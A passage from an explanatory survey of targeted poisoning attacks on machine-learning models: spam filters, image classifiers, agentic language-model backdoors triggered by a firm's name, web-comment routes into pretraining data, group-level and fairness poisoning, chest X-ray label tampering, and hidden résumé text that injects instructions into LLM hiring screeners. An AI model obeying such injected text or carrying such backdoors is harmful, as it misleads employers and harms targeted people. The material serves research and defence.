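Here r_spam(w) is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain w, and r_legit(w) is the share of legitimate ones that do. The filter then moves the score slightly towards a neutral value, so that a word that appeared only once or twice in training has little effect.

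Suppose the filter has learned from 2,500 legitimate emails and 2,500 spam ones, and the competitor's name appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. If the neutral value is 0.5 and weighs as much as one email, the name scores 0.02. The contractor then sends 100 junk emails containing the name, and its score rises to 0.83. The same attack raises a common word's score much less. If "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate emails and 100 spam ones, its score rises only from 0.17 to 0.28. The attack therefore works best on rare words, and the words that identify a particular firm are usually rare.

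SpamBayes combines the scores of a message's most telling words. It labels the message legitimate if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. The table shows the result if the bid has four telling words, each with the same counts as the competitor's name.

| Words the contractor guessed | Combined score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | legitimate |
| 1 | 0.06 | legitimate |
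| 2 | 0.26 | unsure |
| 3 | 0.57 | unsure |
| 4 | 0.95 | spam |

Two correct guesses may be enough, because some email programs also move "unsure" messages out of the inbox.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on an inbox of 5,000 real emails, with 20 legitimate emails as targets. When the attacker sent 300 attack emails and correctly guessed 30% of the words in each target, 60% of the targets changed label. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, the filter mislabelled 32% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep a target email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

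They also tried a cruder attack that fills each junk email with a whole dictionary. It made the filter useless when attack emails were only 1% of the training data, but a user would soon notice the filter failing. The focused attack has little effect on other mail, and a check of each email's effect on the filter's general accuracy failed to detect it.

### Poisoning aimed at one known input

The contractor's junk emails pass inspection because they really are spam. With pictures, the simplest attack is to add the victim's picture to the training data with the wrong label, but anyone who checks the labels could spot it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided this by altering pictures that keep their correct labels. The attacker starts with a base picture b that really belongs to the target label, and turns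 it into a poison p:

p = arg min over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(v)‖² + β·‖x − b‖²

Here v is the victim's picture and φ(x) stands for the features that a network computes from x. In this method, called feature collision, the first term gives the poison almost the same features as the victim's picture, and the second keeps it looking like b. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose v shows a fish and b a dog. A person would label the poison "dog", but the network computes nearly the same features for it as for that particular fish. During training the boundary shifts to put the poison on the "dog" side, and the nearby fish usually ends up there too.

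In a test with dogs and fish, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials with one poison among 1,801 training pictures, and the model's general accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But the conditions were ideal for the attacker. The operator took φ from a public network and trained only the final layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures and so could fit every picture, including the poison.

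When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image failed because the network learned new features that separated it from the victim's picture. They then used 50 poisoned images, about 0.1% of the training data, and laid a faint copy of the victim's picture over each. This worked about 60% of the time when the goal was to have a bird classified as a dog. For faces, they suggest a less artificial overlay. An attacker who wants the system to recognise Bob as Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice.

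Feature collision also depends on knowing φ. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the attack is reliable when the attacker knows the model, but harder against a network with a different φ.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a method that works on networks trained from scratch. Each training step moves the model's weights θ in the direction that reduces the loss on the training data. If the victim's picture were in that data with the target label t, it would push the weights towards giving it that label. The attacker can't put it there, but can alter other pictures, correctly labelled t, so that together they push the weights in nearly the same direction:

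minimise 1 − cos( ∇θ loss(v, t), Σ ∇θ loss(p_i, t) )

The gradients are with respect to the weights, not the input, and the sum runs over all the poisons p_i. This method, called gradient matching, produced the chosen label 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 network when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were altered by at most 16/255. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same test. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the pictures altered by at most 8/255. Each of these figures is an average over ten victim pictures, each tested on eight newly trained networks.

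Poisons made for one network design don't always work on another. In a separate benchmark with the smaller limit, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that design and 8% on VGG11. Making the poisons on several designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's commercial training service. They tried only one victim picture, and the chosen label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in every run.

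### Some victims are easier than others

Success rates vary widely between victims, which these averages don't show. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated gradient matching on 100 pictures of aeroplanes, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks worked on all eight networks trained for each attack, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

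The best predictor of the attack's success was how consistently unpoisoned networks labelled the picture correctly over the course of training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes they labelled correctly most consistently, and 94% of the time on those they labelled correctly least consistently. Part of this gap may not be due to the attack, because across all ten classes the unpoisoned model already gave the chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and label, and most of these presumably involved pictures that were hard to classify. The predictor failed on a dataset with 200 labels and few training pictures for each.

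The amount of poisoned data matters more when the targeted image is easy for the model to classify. With 1% of the training data poisoned, attacks on pictures of dogs nearly always worked. With 0.1%, they worked 66% of the time on pictures that were hard to classify and 26% of the time on easy ones.

As with altered inputs, some labels are harder to force than others. For pictures of ships, the average success rate was 93% for the easiest label and 67% for the hardest. Xu and colleagues estimate a label's difficulty from how far the model's weights must move, in a single step, before the model assigns that label to the victim's picture. In eight of the ten classes, this distance was shorter for the easiest label than for the hardest.

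If the same holds for applications, the people most exposed are those whose files the model already finds hard to place. But poisoning a lender's model would probably be slow, because lenders usually label their training data by whether borrowers repaid. An attacker who wanted files like the victim's to count as bad might have to take out loans and default on them. The attacker would also need to know what the victim's file will contain. In the picture experiments, the attacker has the exact picture the model will later classify, whereas a camera takes a new picture each time a person walks past.

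### Backdoors and the victim's own features

A backdoor doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's input in advance. The attacker adds training examples that carry the trigger and have the target label, so that after training

f(T(x)) = t for nearly every x

An attacker who wants to harm someone but can't add a trigger to that person's file has to choose one that the victim will supply, such as a name, an employer or an address. The trigger has to be distinctive, because a common one would harm everyone who shares it.

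Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared the two kinds of trigger. They trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to produce a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice, rather than a chosen label. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

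| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The company name also worked as a trigger in file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks, so a normal test of ability would not reveal the backdoor. A firm's name can therefore serve as a trigger, and in this test it worked much better than the other trigger, though part of the gap may be because the two came with different kinds of request.

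Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works, usually created a much stronger backdoor than poisoned sample conversations that demonstrated it.

### How many documents a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, but 100 documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of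 training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Training a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But if the trigger were a firm's name, even this simple backdoor could stop the model from giving useful answers about the firm.

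An outsider could get documents into the training data by posting comments on public web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of inserted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. The combined chance is 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting makes that feasible, though Graf and colleagues only simulated the comments, and some real sites would block them.

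They also tested poisoned data meant to make a model favour one firm over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This attack needs no trigger, because the question itself names the firms. They gave the model two answers that differed only in which firm they praised and recorded which answer it assigned the higher probability, in effect using it as a classifier with two labels. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the preference for the attacker's chosen firm from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning on clean data, which teaches a model to answer requests, the figure was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

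The two studies that included later clean training had opposite results for model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models kept more of the backdoor, while in Graf and colleagues' tests, they kept less of the bias. One possible reason is that ordinary tuning data contains many plain questions and answers, which could overwrite a bias in how the model answers such questions. The same data contains almost nothing about a particular file path, so it may be less likely to overwrite a backdoor tied to one.

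The kind of behaviour matters at least as much as the amount of poison. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues' lowest dose for their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, and it shifted the preference by 11 percentage points before tuning and 2 after. Hu and colleagues' lowest dose was similar, and a few attempts still succeeded. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need to turn a finished assistant against a particular firm.

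### Models that keep adapting in use

Some models continue to learn after deployment, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for the operator to retrain them. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier adjusts itself to each batch of incoming pictures, for example to cope with fog or a new camera. It does this without correct labels, using only the pictures themselves. Many networks rescale their internal values using the average and spread across the batch, so one user's pictures can affect the labels given to another's. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes earlier attacks that exploited this by slipping a few malicious inputs into a batch.

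Those attacks either lowered accuracy overall or pushed every picture of one class to the target label, which makes that label suspiciously frequent. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only pictures with a trigger. The attacker needs the original model, which may be public, but doesn't need to know the adaptation method or see anyone else's pictures. They rehearse the attack on their own pictures, using some to stand in for the victim's and others for uninvolved users'. They adjust the rest until the victim's stand-ins get the target label and the uninvolved users' stand-ins keep their labels.

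The goals of attack and stealth conflicted in 99.9% of the steps. Adding them together gave a success rate of 38%, while putting the attack first and stealth second gave 91%. Across three sets of pictures, two triggers and five adaptation methods, pictures with the trigger got the target label between 67% and 97% of the time, compared with less than 4% without the attack.

Averaging the model's weights over many updates cut the success rate to about 13%, but the attacker could raise it to 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious pictures.

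As with other backdoors, the trigger has to be in the victim's picture. The attacker could stick a patch on an object that the victim's camera will record, or mark material that the victim later submits. The malicious pictures must also be in the same batch as the victim's. An attacker who can't see when the victim uses the service would have to keep sending malicious pictures and hope that some end up in the victim's batch.

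## How can a whole group be made to receive the wrong label?

An attacker can make a model misclassify a whole group by adding training examples that resemble the group's members but carry the wrong label. Unlike in poisoning aimed at one input, the attacker doesn't need to know anyone's input in advance, and the attack also harms people the model first classifies long afterward. Some groups are much easier to attack than others, and the model's overall accuracy often barely changes.

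### How the attack works

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the group by a filter function F, which gives 1 for inputs that belong to the group and 0 for all others. Let f be the model trained on clean data and f_p the model trained on poisoned data. The attacker wants a large increase in errors inside the group and a small one outside it:

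group damage = P( f_p(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1 ) − P( f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1 )

collateral damage = P( f_p(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0 ) − P( f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0 )

They measure both on new inputs, to check that the attack affects the whole group and not just a few examples the model has memorised. The attacker can add training examples but can't change or remove existing ones, and never sees the real training data or the model's weights. The attacker does have similar data and, in most of the tests, knows the model's design.

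The attacker can choose the group by its recorded attributes, such as everyone of the same race, sex and level of education. They can also train a surrogate model, compute its internal features for each input, and use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the inputs into, say, 100 clusters. The clusters don't match everyday categories exactly, but one cluster in a set of portraits consisted mainly of older white men.

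In the simplest attack, label flipping, the attacker takes examples of the group from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. For instance, an attacker who wanted nurses from one town to be refused loans would add records of creditworthy nurses from that town labelled "refuse".

### How much damage it does

Jagielski and colleagues tested label flipping on CIFAR-10 photographs, UTKFace portraits classified by gender, IMDB film reviews classified as positive or negative, and US census records from the Adult dataset, classified by whether the person earns more than $50,000. The table shows averages for the five worst-hit clusters, with about one poisoned example for each genuine member and damage in percentage points.

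| Data and model | Accuracy before the attack | Poisoned examples | Group damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small network | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 121 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer trained | 84.6% | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers trained | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
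| IMDB, BERT, last layers trained | 88.9% | 171 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers trained | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

These are the five worst-hit clusters, so damage to a typical cluster would be lower. Still, the amounts of poisoned data are small; the 38 poisoned portraits made up about half a percent of the training data.

Groups chosen by recorded features were usually harder to attack. With two poisoned examples for each genuine one, accuracy in the census data fell from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. In the portraits, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for people over 60 in a category that covers Latino and Middle Eastern faces. That drop was 40 points at every level of poisoning, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of such people. The gender classifier receives only pixels, so it must have learned features that separate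 people by age and race without being trained to do so.

Clusters work better because they follow distinctions that the model makes. On CIFAR-10, clusters based on a network's last layer led to 32.7 points of damage, compared with 18.7 for clusters based on raw pixels. The advantage shrinks if the attacker's surrogate has a different design from the target model. When Jagielski and colleagues formed clusters with a ResNet-50 and attacked a VGG-16, most groups lost only 15 or 16 points.

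With pictures, the attacker can also adjust the poisoned examples after flipping their labels. One method uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would alter the trained model's loss on the group. A faster version treats all of training as a single gradient step. On ten groups of portraits, with only the last layer trained, plain label flipping did 8.4 points of damage, the faster version 15.5 and influence functions 38.6. Influence functions took 5.4 hours per attack, and the faster version took 40 seconds. When the whole network was trained, influence functions were too slow to use and the faster version did less damage than plain flipping.

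### Why overall accuracy hides the harm

If the group makes up a share p of all cases, overall accuracy falls by

p · (group damage) + (1 − p) · (collateral damage)

Suppose the group makes up 1% of cases, its error rate rises from 5% to 45%, and nobody else is affected. Overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 percentage points. In a test of 10,000 cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time would vary by about 0.3 points by chance, so an operator would have little reason to investigate. The test would include about 100 members of the group, and errors on them would rise from about five to 45, but the operator would notice this only by counting the group's errors separately.

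In practice, the damage to cases outside the group may be easier to notice than the harm to the group itself. For the small CIFAR-10 network in the table, an average cluster is 1% of cases, so attacking one would lower overall accuracy by about 1.7 points, only 0.3 of which would come from the targeted group.

### A proof that some models can't resist

Jagielski and colleagues prove that a model has no defence against these attacks if it gives everyone in a group the label most common among that group's training examples and ignores the examples from other groups. They assume that there are two labels and k separate groups, and that the model can tell which group an input belongs to.

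If n training examples are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. The attacker adds a copy of each example in that group with the opposite label. The group now has equal numbers of both labels, and the data would be identical if the attacker's labels were the true ones and the original labels were fake. An algorithm that picks the right label in one of these situations must pick the wrong one in the other, so no algorithm can do better than chance across both.

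The attack can require far fewer than n/k poisoned examples when groups differ in size. With 1,000 examples and five groups, n/k is 200. But if the smallest group is 1% of the population, it will have about ten examples, and 20 poisoned ones will be enough in more than 99% of samples. *Fragile Giants*, by Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), extends the argument to groups of any size. An attacker who can change existing labels needs to flip just over half of the group's labels.

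Real models fit these assumptions only partly. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and some large linear models treat groups in this local way, and there is some evidence that neural networks do too. But in Jagielski and colleagues' tests, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples for each genuine one. The proof also covers only automatic defences, and a person who knows the correct labels can tell the genuine examples from the poisoned ones.

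The symmetry in the proof helps explain why automatic filters are unreliable. One filter, TRIM, repeatedly trains the model and discards the examples it fits worst. On the portraits, TRIM removed all 48 points of damage to one group, but damage to another rose from 24 points to 26. Once the model fits the poisoned examples better than the genuine ones, the filter discards the genuine ones.

### What makes a group vulnerable

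Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poison it takes to get at least half of a group misclassified. They attacked 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in the Adult census data, always with a linear classifier. Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it was a good predictor. The best predictor was

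L(f_t) − L(f)

where L is the loss on the clean training data, f is the clean model, and f_t is the best available model that misclassifies at least half of the group. If the difference is small, a model can get the group wrong and still fit everyone else, so the genuine data put up little resistance. A group on the edge of the data is therefore easier to attack than one surrounded by similar people with the correct label, even if both lie equally close to the boundary.

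When the two labels overlapped heavily in the artificial data, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, attacking the hardest group that Rose and colleagues illustrate took poison equal to 3.5% of the training data. In a dataset where the labels were well separated, the amount needed ranged from about 5% to 36%.

A group's description is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. In the census data, attacking women in clerical jobs took poisoned data equal to 7% of the training data if their recorded relationship status was "not in family", but 2% if it was "unmarried", although the two groups were similar in size and the model had classified both perfectly. The number of people with the same features but the opposite label partly indicates the risk, since their data already pushes the model toward the label the attacker wants. But groups that also matched on this number still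 varied widely in how much poisoned data the attack needed.

### Are larger models more exposed?

Larger models were more vulnerable in most of Gupta and colleagues' 1,626 experiments. They flipped labels in the census data, in CivilComments (online comments classified as toxic or not) and in CelebA (celebrity photographs classified by gender). Flipping two thirds of a group's labels damaged the largest model more than the smallest by 89% on the census data, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. When they flipped half the group's labels, there was no difference between the two models on the photographs.

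A larger model can bend its decision boundary around one group without changing how it labels similar examples. A simple model lacks that flexibility, so correctly labelled examples nearby protect the group. The difference was clearest for medium-sized groups, such as a set of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists. Poisoning lowered accuracy on such comments by two points for BERT Tiny and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. For the largest groups, model size hardly mattered, because the poison made up a substantial part of all the data.

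The smallest groups suffered little damage on any model, an average of four points for comments and nine for photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, in which the smallest group is the easiest to attack. The models probably didn't treat these small groups as units, so a few false labels didn't affect how they classified new members. Rose and colleagues found that group size doesn't matter, but they measured how much poison was needed, whereas Gupta and colleagues used more poison on larger groups, in proportion to their size.

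Their largest text model, DistilBERT, is tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's language models. Studies of other kinds of poisoning also disagree about whether larger models retain more of the poisoning's effect after further training on clean data.

### More errors, or one unfavourable label

A group's error rate doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose 50 of a group's 100 applicants deserve approval. A system that wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly approves 20 still approves 50 people, while one that wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly approves nobody approves only ten. Both systems make 40 errors, so group damage is the same in both cases.

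An attacker who wants the group to get a particular label t has a different condition to meet:

P( f_p(x) = t | F(x) = 1 ) ≥ r

Here r is the share of the group that must get the label. Rose and colleagues use this condition with r set to 50%. In the census data they included only people with low incomes, and the target label was "above $50,000". A lender's model with that error would favour the group at first, but its members might later struggle to repay their loans. Jagielski and colleagues count any error as a success, but they give all the poisoned examples in a group the same label, so their attack probably pushes most of the group towards that label.

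### Attacks on fairness

Some attackers may care less about a group's error rate than about how it compares with another group's. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, attack disparate impact, the ratio

D = P( favourable label | disadvantaged group ) / P( favourable label | advantaged group )

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb is that D should be at least 0.8. To lower D, the attacker first assigns everyone the opposite of the label they want the model to give, so the disadvantaged group gets "favourable" and the advantaged group gets "unfavourable". They then search for poison that makes the model as wrong as possible by those labels. The search starts from real records with flipped labels and adjusts their features by following the gradient.

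Solans and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of about 6,000 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which records whether police rearrested each one within two years. The poisoned model gave more wrong unfavourable labels to the disadvantaged group and more wrong favourable ones to the advantaged group, with a modest loss of overall accuracy. When the attacker had no access to the model, the attack became erratic once poison exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. In artificial data, wrong unfavourable labels for the disadvantaged group became slightly less common. The gap between the groups still widened because the advantaged group got more wrong favourable labels, so a worse fairness score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in the disadvantaged group got a worse label.

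*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) presents two poisoning attacks meant to widen the gap between how often men and women get the favourable label, both overall and among those who deserve it. The anchoring attack places poisoned records right next to genuine ones from the same group but gives them the opposite label. For example, it adds records of women labelled "unfavourable" next to those of deserving women, and records of men labelled "favourable" next to those of undeserving men. The influence attack searches for poisoned records that strengthen the statistical link between a person's sex and their distance from the decision boundary.

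On COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, the influence attack widened the gaps most. Anchoring usually widened them more than Solans and colleagues' objective did, and it reduced accuracy less. An attack designed only to lower accuracy was poor at widening the gaps, so a model's resistance to ordinary poisoning is a poor predictor of its resistance to these attacks.

### When the model must treat groups equally

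Some developers train models under a rule that limits the gap between groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that such rules can make poisoning more effective. The rule they studied, equalised odds, compares error rates separately for people whose correct label is positive and people whose correct label is negative. The gap is the larger of the two differences between the groups:

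Δ = max over y of | P( f(x) ≠ y | group 0, y ) − P( f(x) ≠ y | group 1, y ) |

The attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy. In the weaker version of the attack, they only chose which genuine records to add, without inventing or relabeling any. The table shows the gap between Black and white defendants on new COMPAS cases, before and after the attacker added 10% more data in this way.

| Limit on the gap in training | No attack | Strongest attack of this kind |
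|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The stricter the rule, the larger the gap after the attack. Most of the added records belonged to the smallest category, Black defendants with the less common label. A few odd records there barely affect an ordinary model, but a model under the rule has to equalise error rates across categories, so each record in a small category has a large effect. The model became less accurate on white defendants, the majority, in order to satisfy the rule on the poisoned data. Without the rule, Black defendants lost more accuracy.

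These figures come from an unusually easy version of COMPAS. Ordinary models do little better on the original dataset than always giving the most common label, so Chang and colleagues removed the cases that a model found hardest from the clean training data and the test data, and made them available to the attacker. The attack might have less effect if the hard cases were left in.

An attacker can also choose how to divide the effort between harming accuracy and harming fairness. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) uses a weight between 0 and 1 to set this balance. Before poisoning, a COMPAS model trained to keep the gap between groups under 0.05 had 94.8% accuracy and a gap of 0.082 on new cases. Adding genuine records chosen only to harm accuracy cut accuracy to 79.6% but narrowed the gap to 0.061, presumably because it harmed both groups similarly.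 Records chosen only to harm fairness widened the gap to 0.185, with accuracy at 80.2%. When the attacker could also alter the records' features, the gap reached 0.207 with accuracy at 89.7%, so the least fair model was also the most accurate of the poisoned ones. The high starting accuracy suggests that this version of COMPAS was also tidy.

### Missed pneumonia in chosen groups of patients

The clearest case of forcing one harmful label on a whole group is a study of chest X-rays. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 26,684 images to detect signs of pneumonia. They chose one group of patients at a time, by sex, age or both, and changed a share of that group's labels from pneumonia to "no finding". Because they never changed labels the other way, the changes could teach the model only to miss disease. The attacker needs access to the labels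 but not to the images.

They repeated this for 17 groups, with the share of changed labels ranging from 5% to 100%, and tested the models on correctly labelled images. The main measure was the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model labels as healthy. They fitted a curve to the difference between the group's miss rate and everyone's as the share of changed labels rose, and used its slope as a vulnerability score, ν. A positive score means that the group's miss rate rises relative to everyone's as more labels are changed.

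| Group attacked | Original hospital data | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Aged 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Aged 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Aged 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

CheXpert and MIMIC are collections from elsewhere that were not used in training. The bias carried over to them for every group except the youngest, and neither collection includes children. A hospital that bought such a model could therefore find it biased against its own patients.

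The scores don't measure how many more patients the model missed, and they don't rule out harm to other groups. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted women, men scored −3.91, but men would get a negative score even if their own miss rate stayed the same, because women's errors raise the overall rate. Attacks also affected patients similar to those targeted. Poisoning the labels of people aged 60–80 gave those aged 40–60 a score of 1.74.

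Which groups are most at risk is only partly clear. On all three network designs tested, the youngest age group was the most vulnerable and people aged 40–60 were the least. Women were more vulnerable than men on one design and less vulnerable on the other two. Smaller groups were much more vulnerable by two alternative scores, but vulnerability measured by ν had no clear relationship with group size.

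The bias would get past several common checks, although Kulkarni and colleagues overstate this by calling it undetectable. They also poisoned the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, so a check against those labels would count many missed cases as correct. Altering three quarters of women's pneumonia labels significantly changed the model's miss rate for women, but not its overall performance or its area under the ROC curve for women, a standard summary of performance.

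Even a comparison of miss rates between groups can fail to reveal the attack. Before the attack, the model missed pneumonia less often in patients under 20 than in patients overall. With half of their pneumonia labels changed, their miss rate was still four points below the overall rate, and with three quarters changed, it was five points above. At some fraction in between, the two rates would match, and the model would look fair on this measure. Comparing the group's miss rate with its rate under an earlier, clean model would reveal the change.

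### Altered inputs after training

Groups can also differ in how easily an attacker can alter their inputs once the model is in use. In the three-label application system, suppose the system correctly approves a typical application from one group at (2, 1) and one from another group at (1.5, 1). The first is 2.24 from the nearest tie for "refuse", and the second is 1.79 away. A saboteur limited to a change of 2 could get only the second group's typical application refused, even though the system is equally accurate for both groups.

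The one-pixel tests found differences of this kind between classes of picture but did not compare groups of people. To test for differences between groups, researchers would need to attack correctly classified inputs from each group and compare the sizes of the changes needed. Poisoning could also create such a difference by moving the boundary towards a group but not past its members. Their error rate would stay the same, but a smaller change would be enough to misclassify each of them.

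## How does the choice of label decide who is harmed and how badly?

The harm a forced label does depends on how often the attacker can get it, how often someone acts on it, and what that action costs the victim. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, use the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, which combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood. For a target label t, this gives

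expected harm = P(t) × P(action | t) × C(t)

P(t) is the attack success rate for label t, P(action | t) is the chance that the operator acts on the label before anyone corrects it, and C(t) is how much the action harms the victim. Most experiments on targeted attacks measure only P(t).

The same error can be trivial or serious, depending on what the operator does with the label. Tan and colleagues give the example of a program that scores essays slightly inaccurately. The errors matter little if students use the scores as feedback on homework, but in a national exam they can keep someone out of a university.

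### A blocked account or a manual check

Suppose an attacker can tamper with a customer's record at a bank whose fraud classifier can output "block account" or "manual check". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Target label | Success rate | Chance of action | Cost to the customer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Manual check" | 70% | 100% | 30 | 21 |
| "Block account", no review | 20% | 100% | 500 | 100 |
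| "Block account", review catches 90% of wrong blocks | 20% | 10% | 500 | 10 |

Without review, targeting "block account" does nearly five times as much harm as targeting "manual check", although it succeeds far less often. The two do equal harm when review catches 79% of wrong blocks, and above that rate "manual check" is the more harmful target.

Review helps the customer less than it appears to in the last row. It cuts the harm from "block account" by 90%, but an attacker who switches to "manual check" still does 21 of harm. The block also harms the customer until a reviewer lifts it. If the customer loses 30 in time and trouble before then, the expected harm from "block account" is 0.2 × (0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 30), or 15.4.

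The harm also depends on how quickly a review corrects the error. Suppose the harm of 500 comes from losing the account for ten days, at 50 a day. A review that lifts every wrong block but takes three days leaves an expected harm of 30, compared with 10 for an immediate review that misses one wrong block in ten.

Attacks that force a mild label are also easier to repeat. A bank can check the same customer many times, and five attempts at "manual check" cost the customer 105 on average, slightly more than one attempt at an unreviewed block.

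An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers. Marshall and colleagues describe attacks that flood the people monitoring a system with false alarms they can't distinguish from real ones. If reviewers then caught only 50% of wrong blocks instead of 90%, the expected harm from "block account" would rise from 10 to 50.

### Résumés that promote their authors

Many employers now use language models to screen applications, and some applicants add text meant to change how the model judges them, which is a form of prompt injection. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 real job postings. They paired candidates with jobs similar to their experience, drew 150 pairs, and had each model they tested label the candidate "not match", "potential match" or "strong match".

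They then added text that a human reader would not see. The text was an instruction to the model, a list of keywords from the job posting, invented work experience, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They tried each form in four places in the résumé. The table shows how often the label rose on six of the twelve model set-ups, averaged over the four places.

| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | False notice |
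|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The false notice usually worked best and keywords worst. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason at length made it far more resistant. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

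Mu and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it raised the applicant's label at all, even from "not match" to "potential match". That rise doesn't help the applicant if the employer interviews only strong matches, so their success rates are upper limits on how often an attack reaches the top label.

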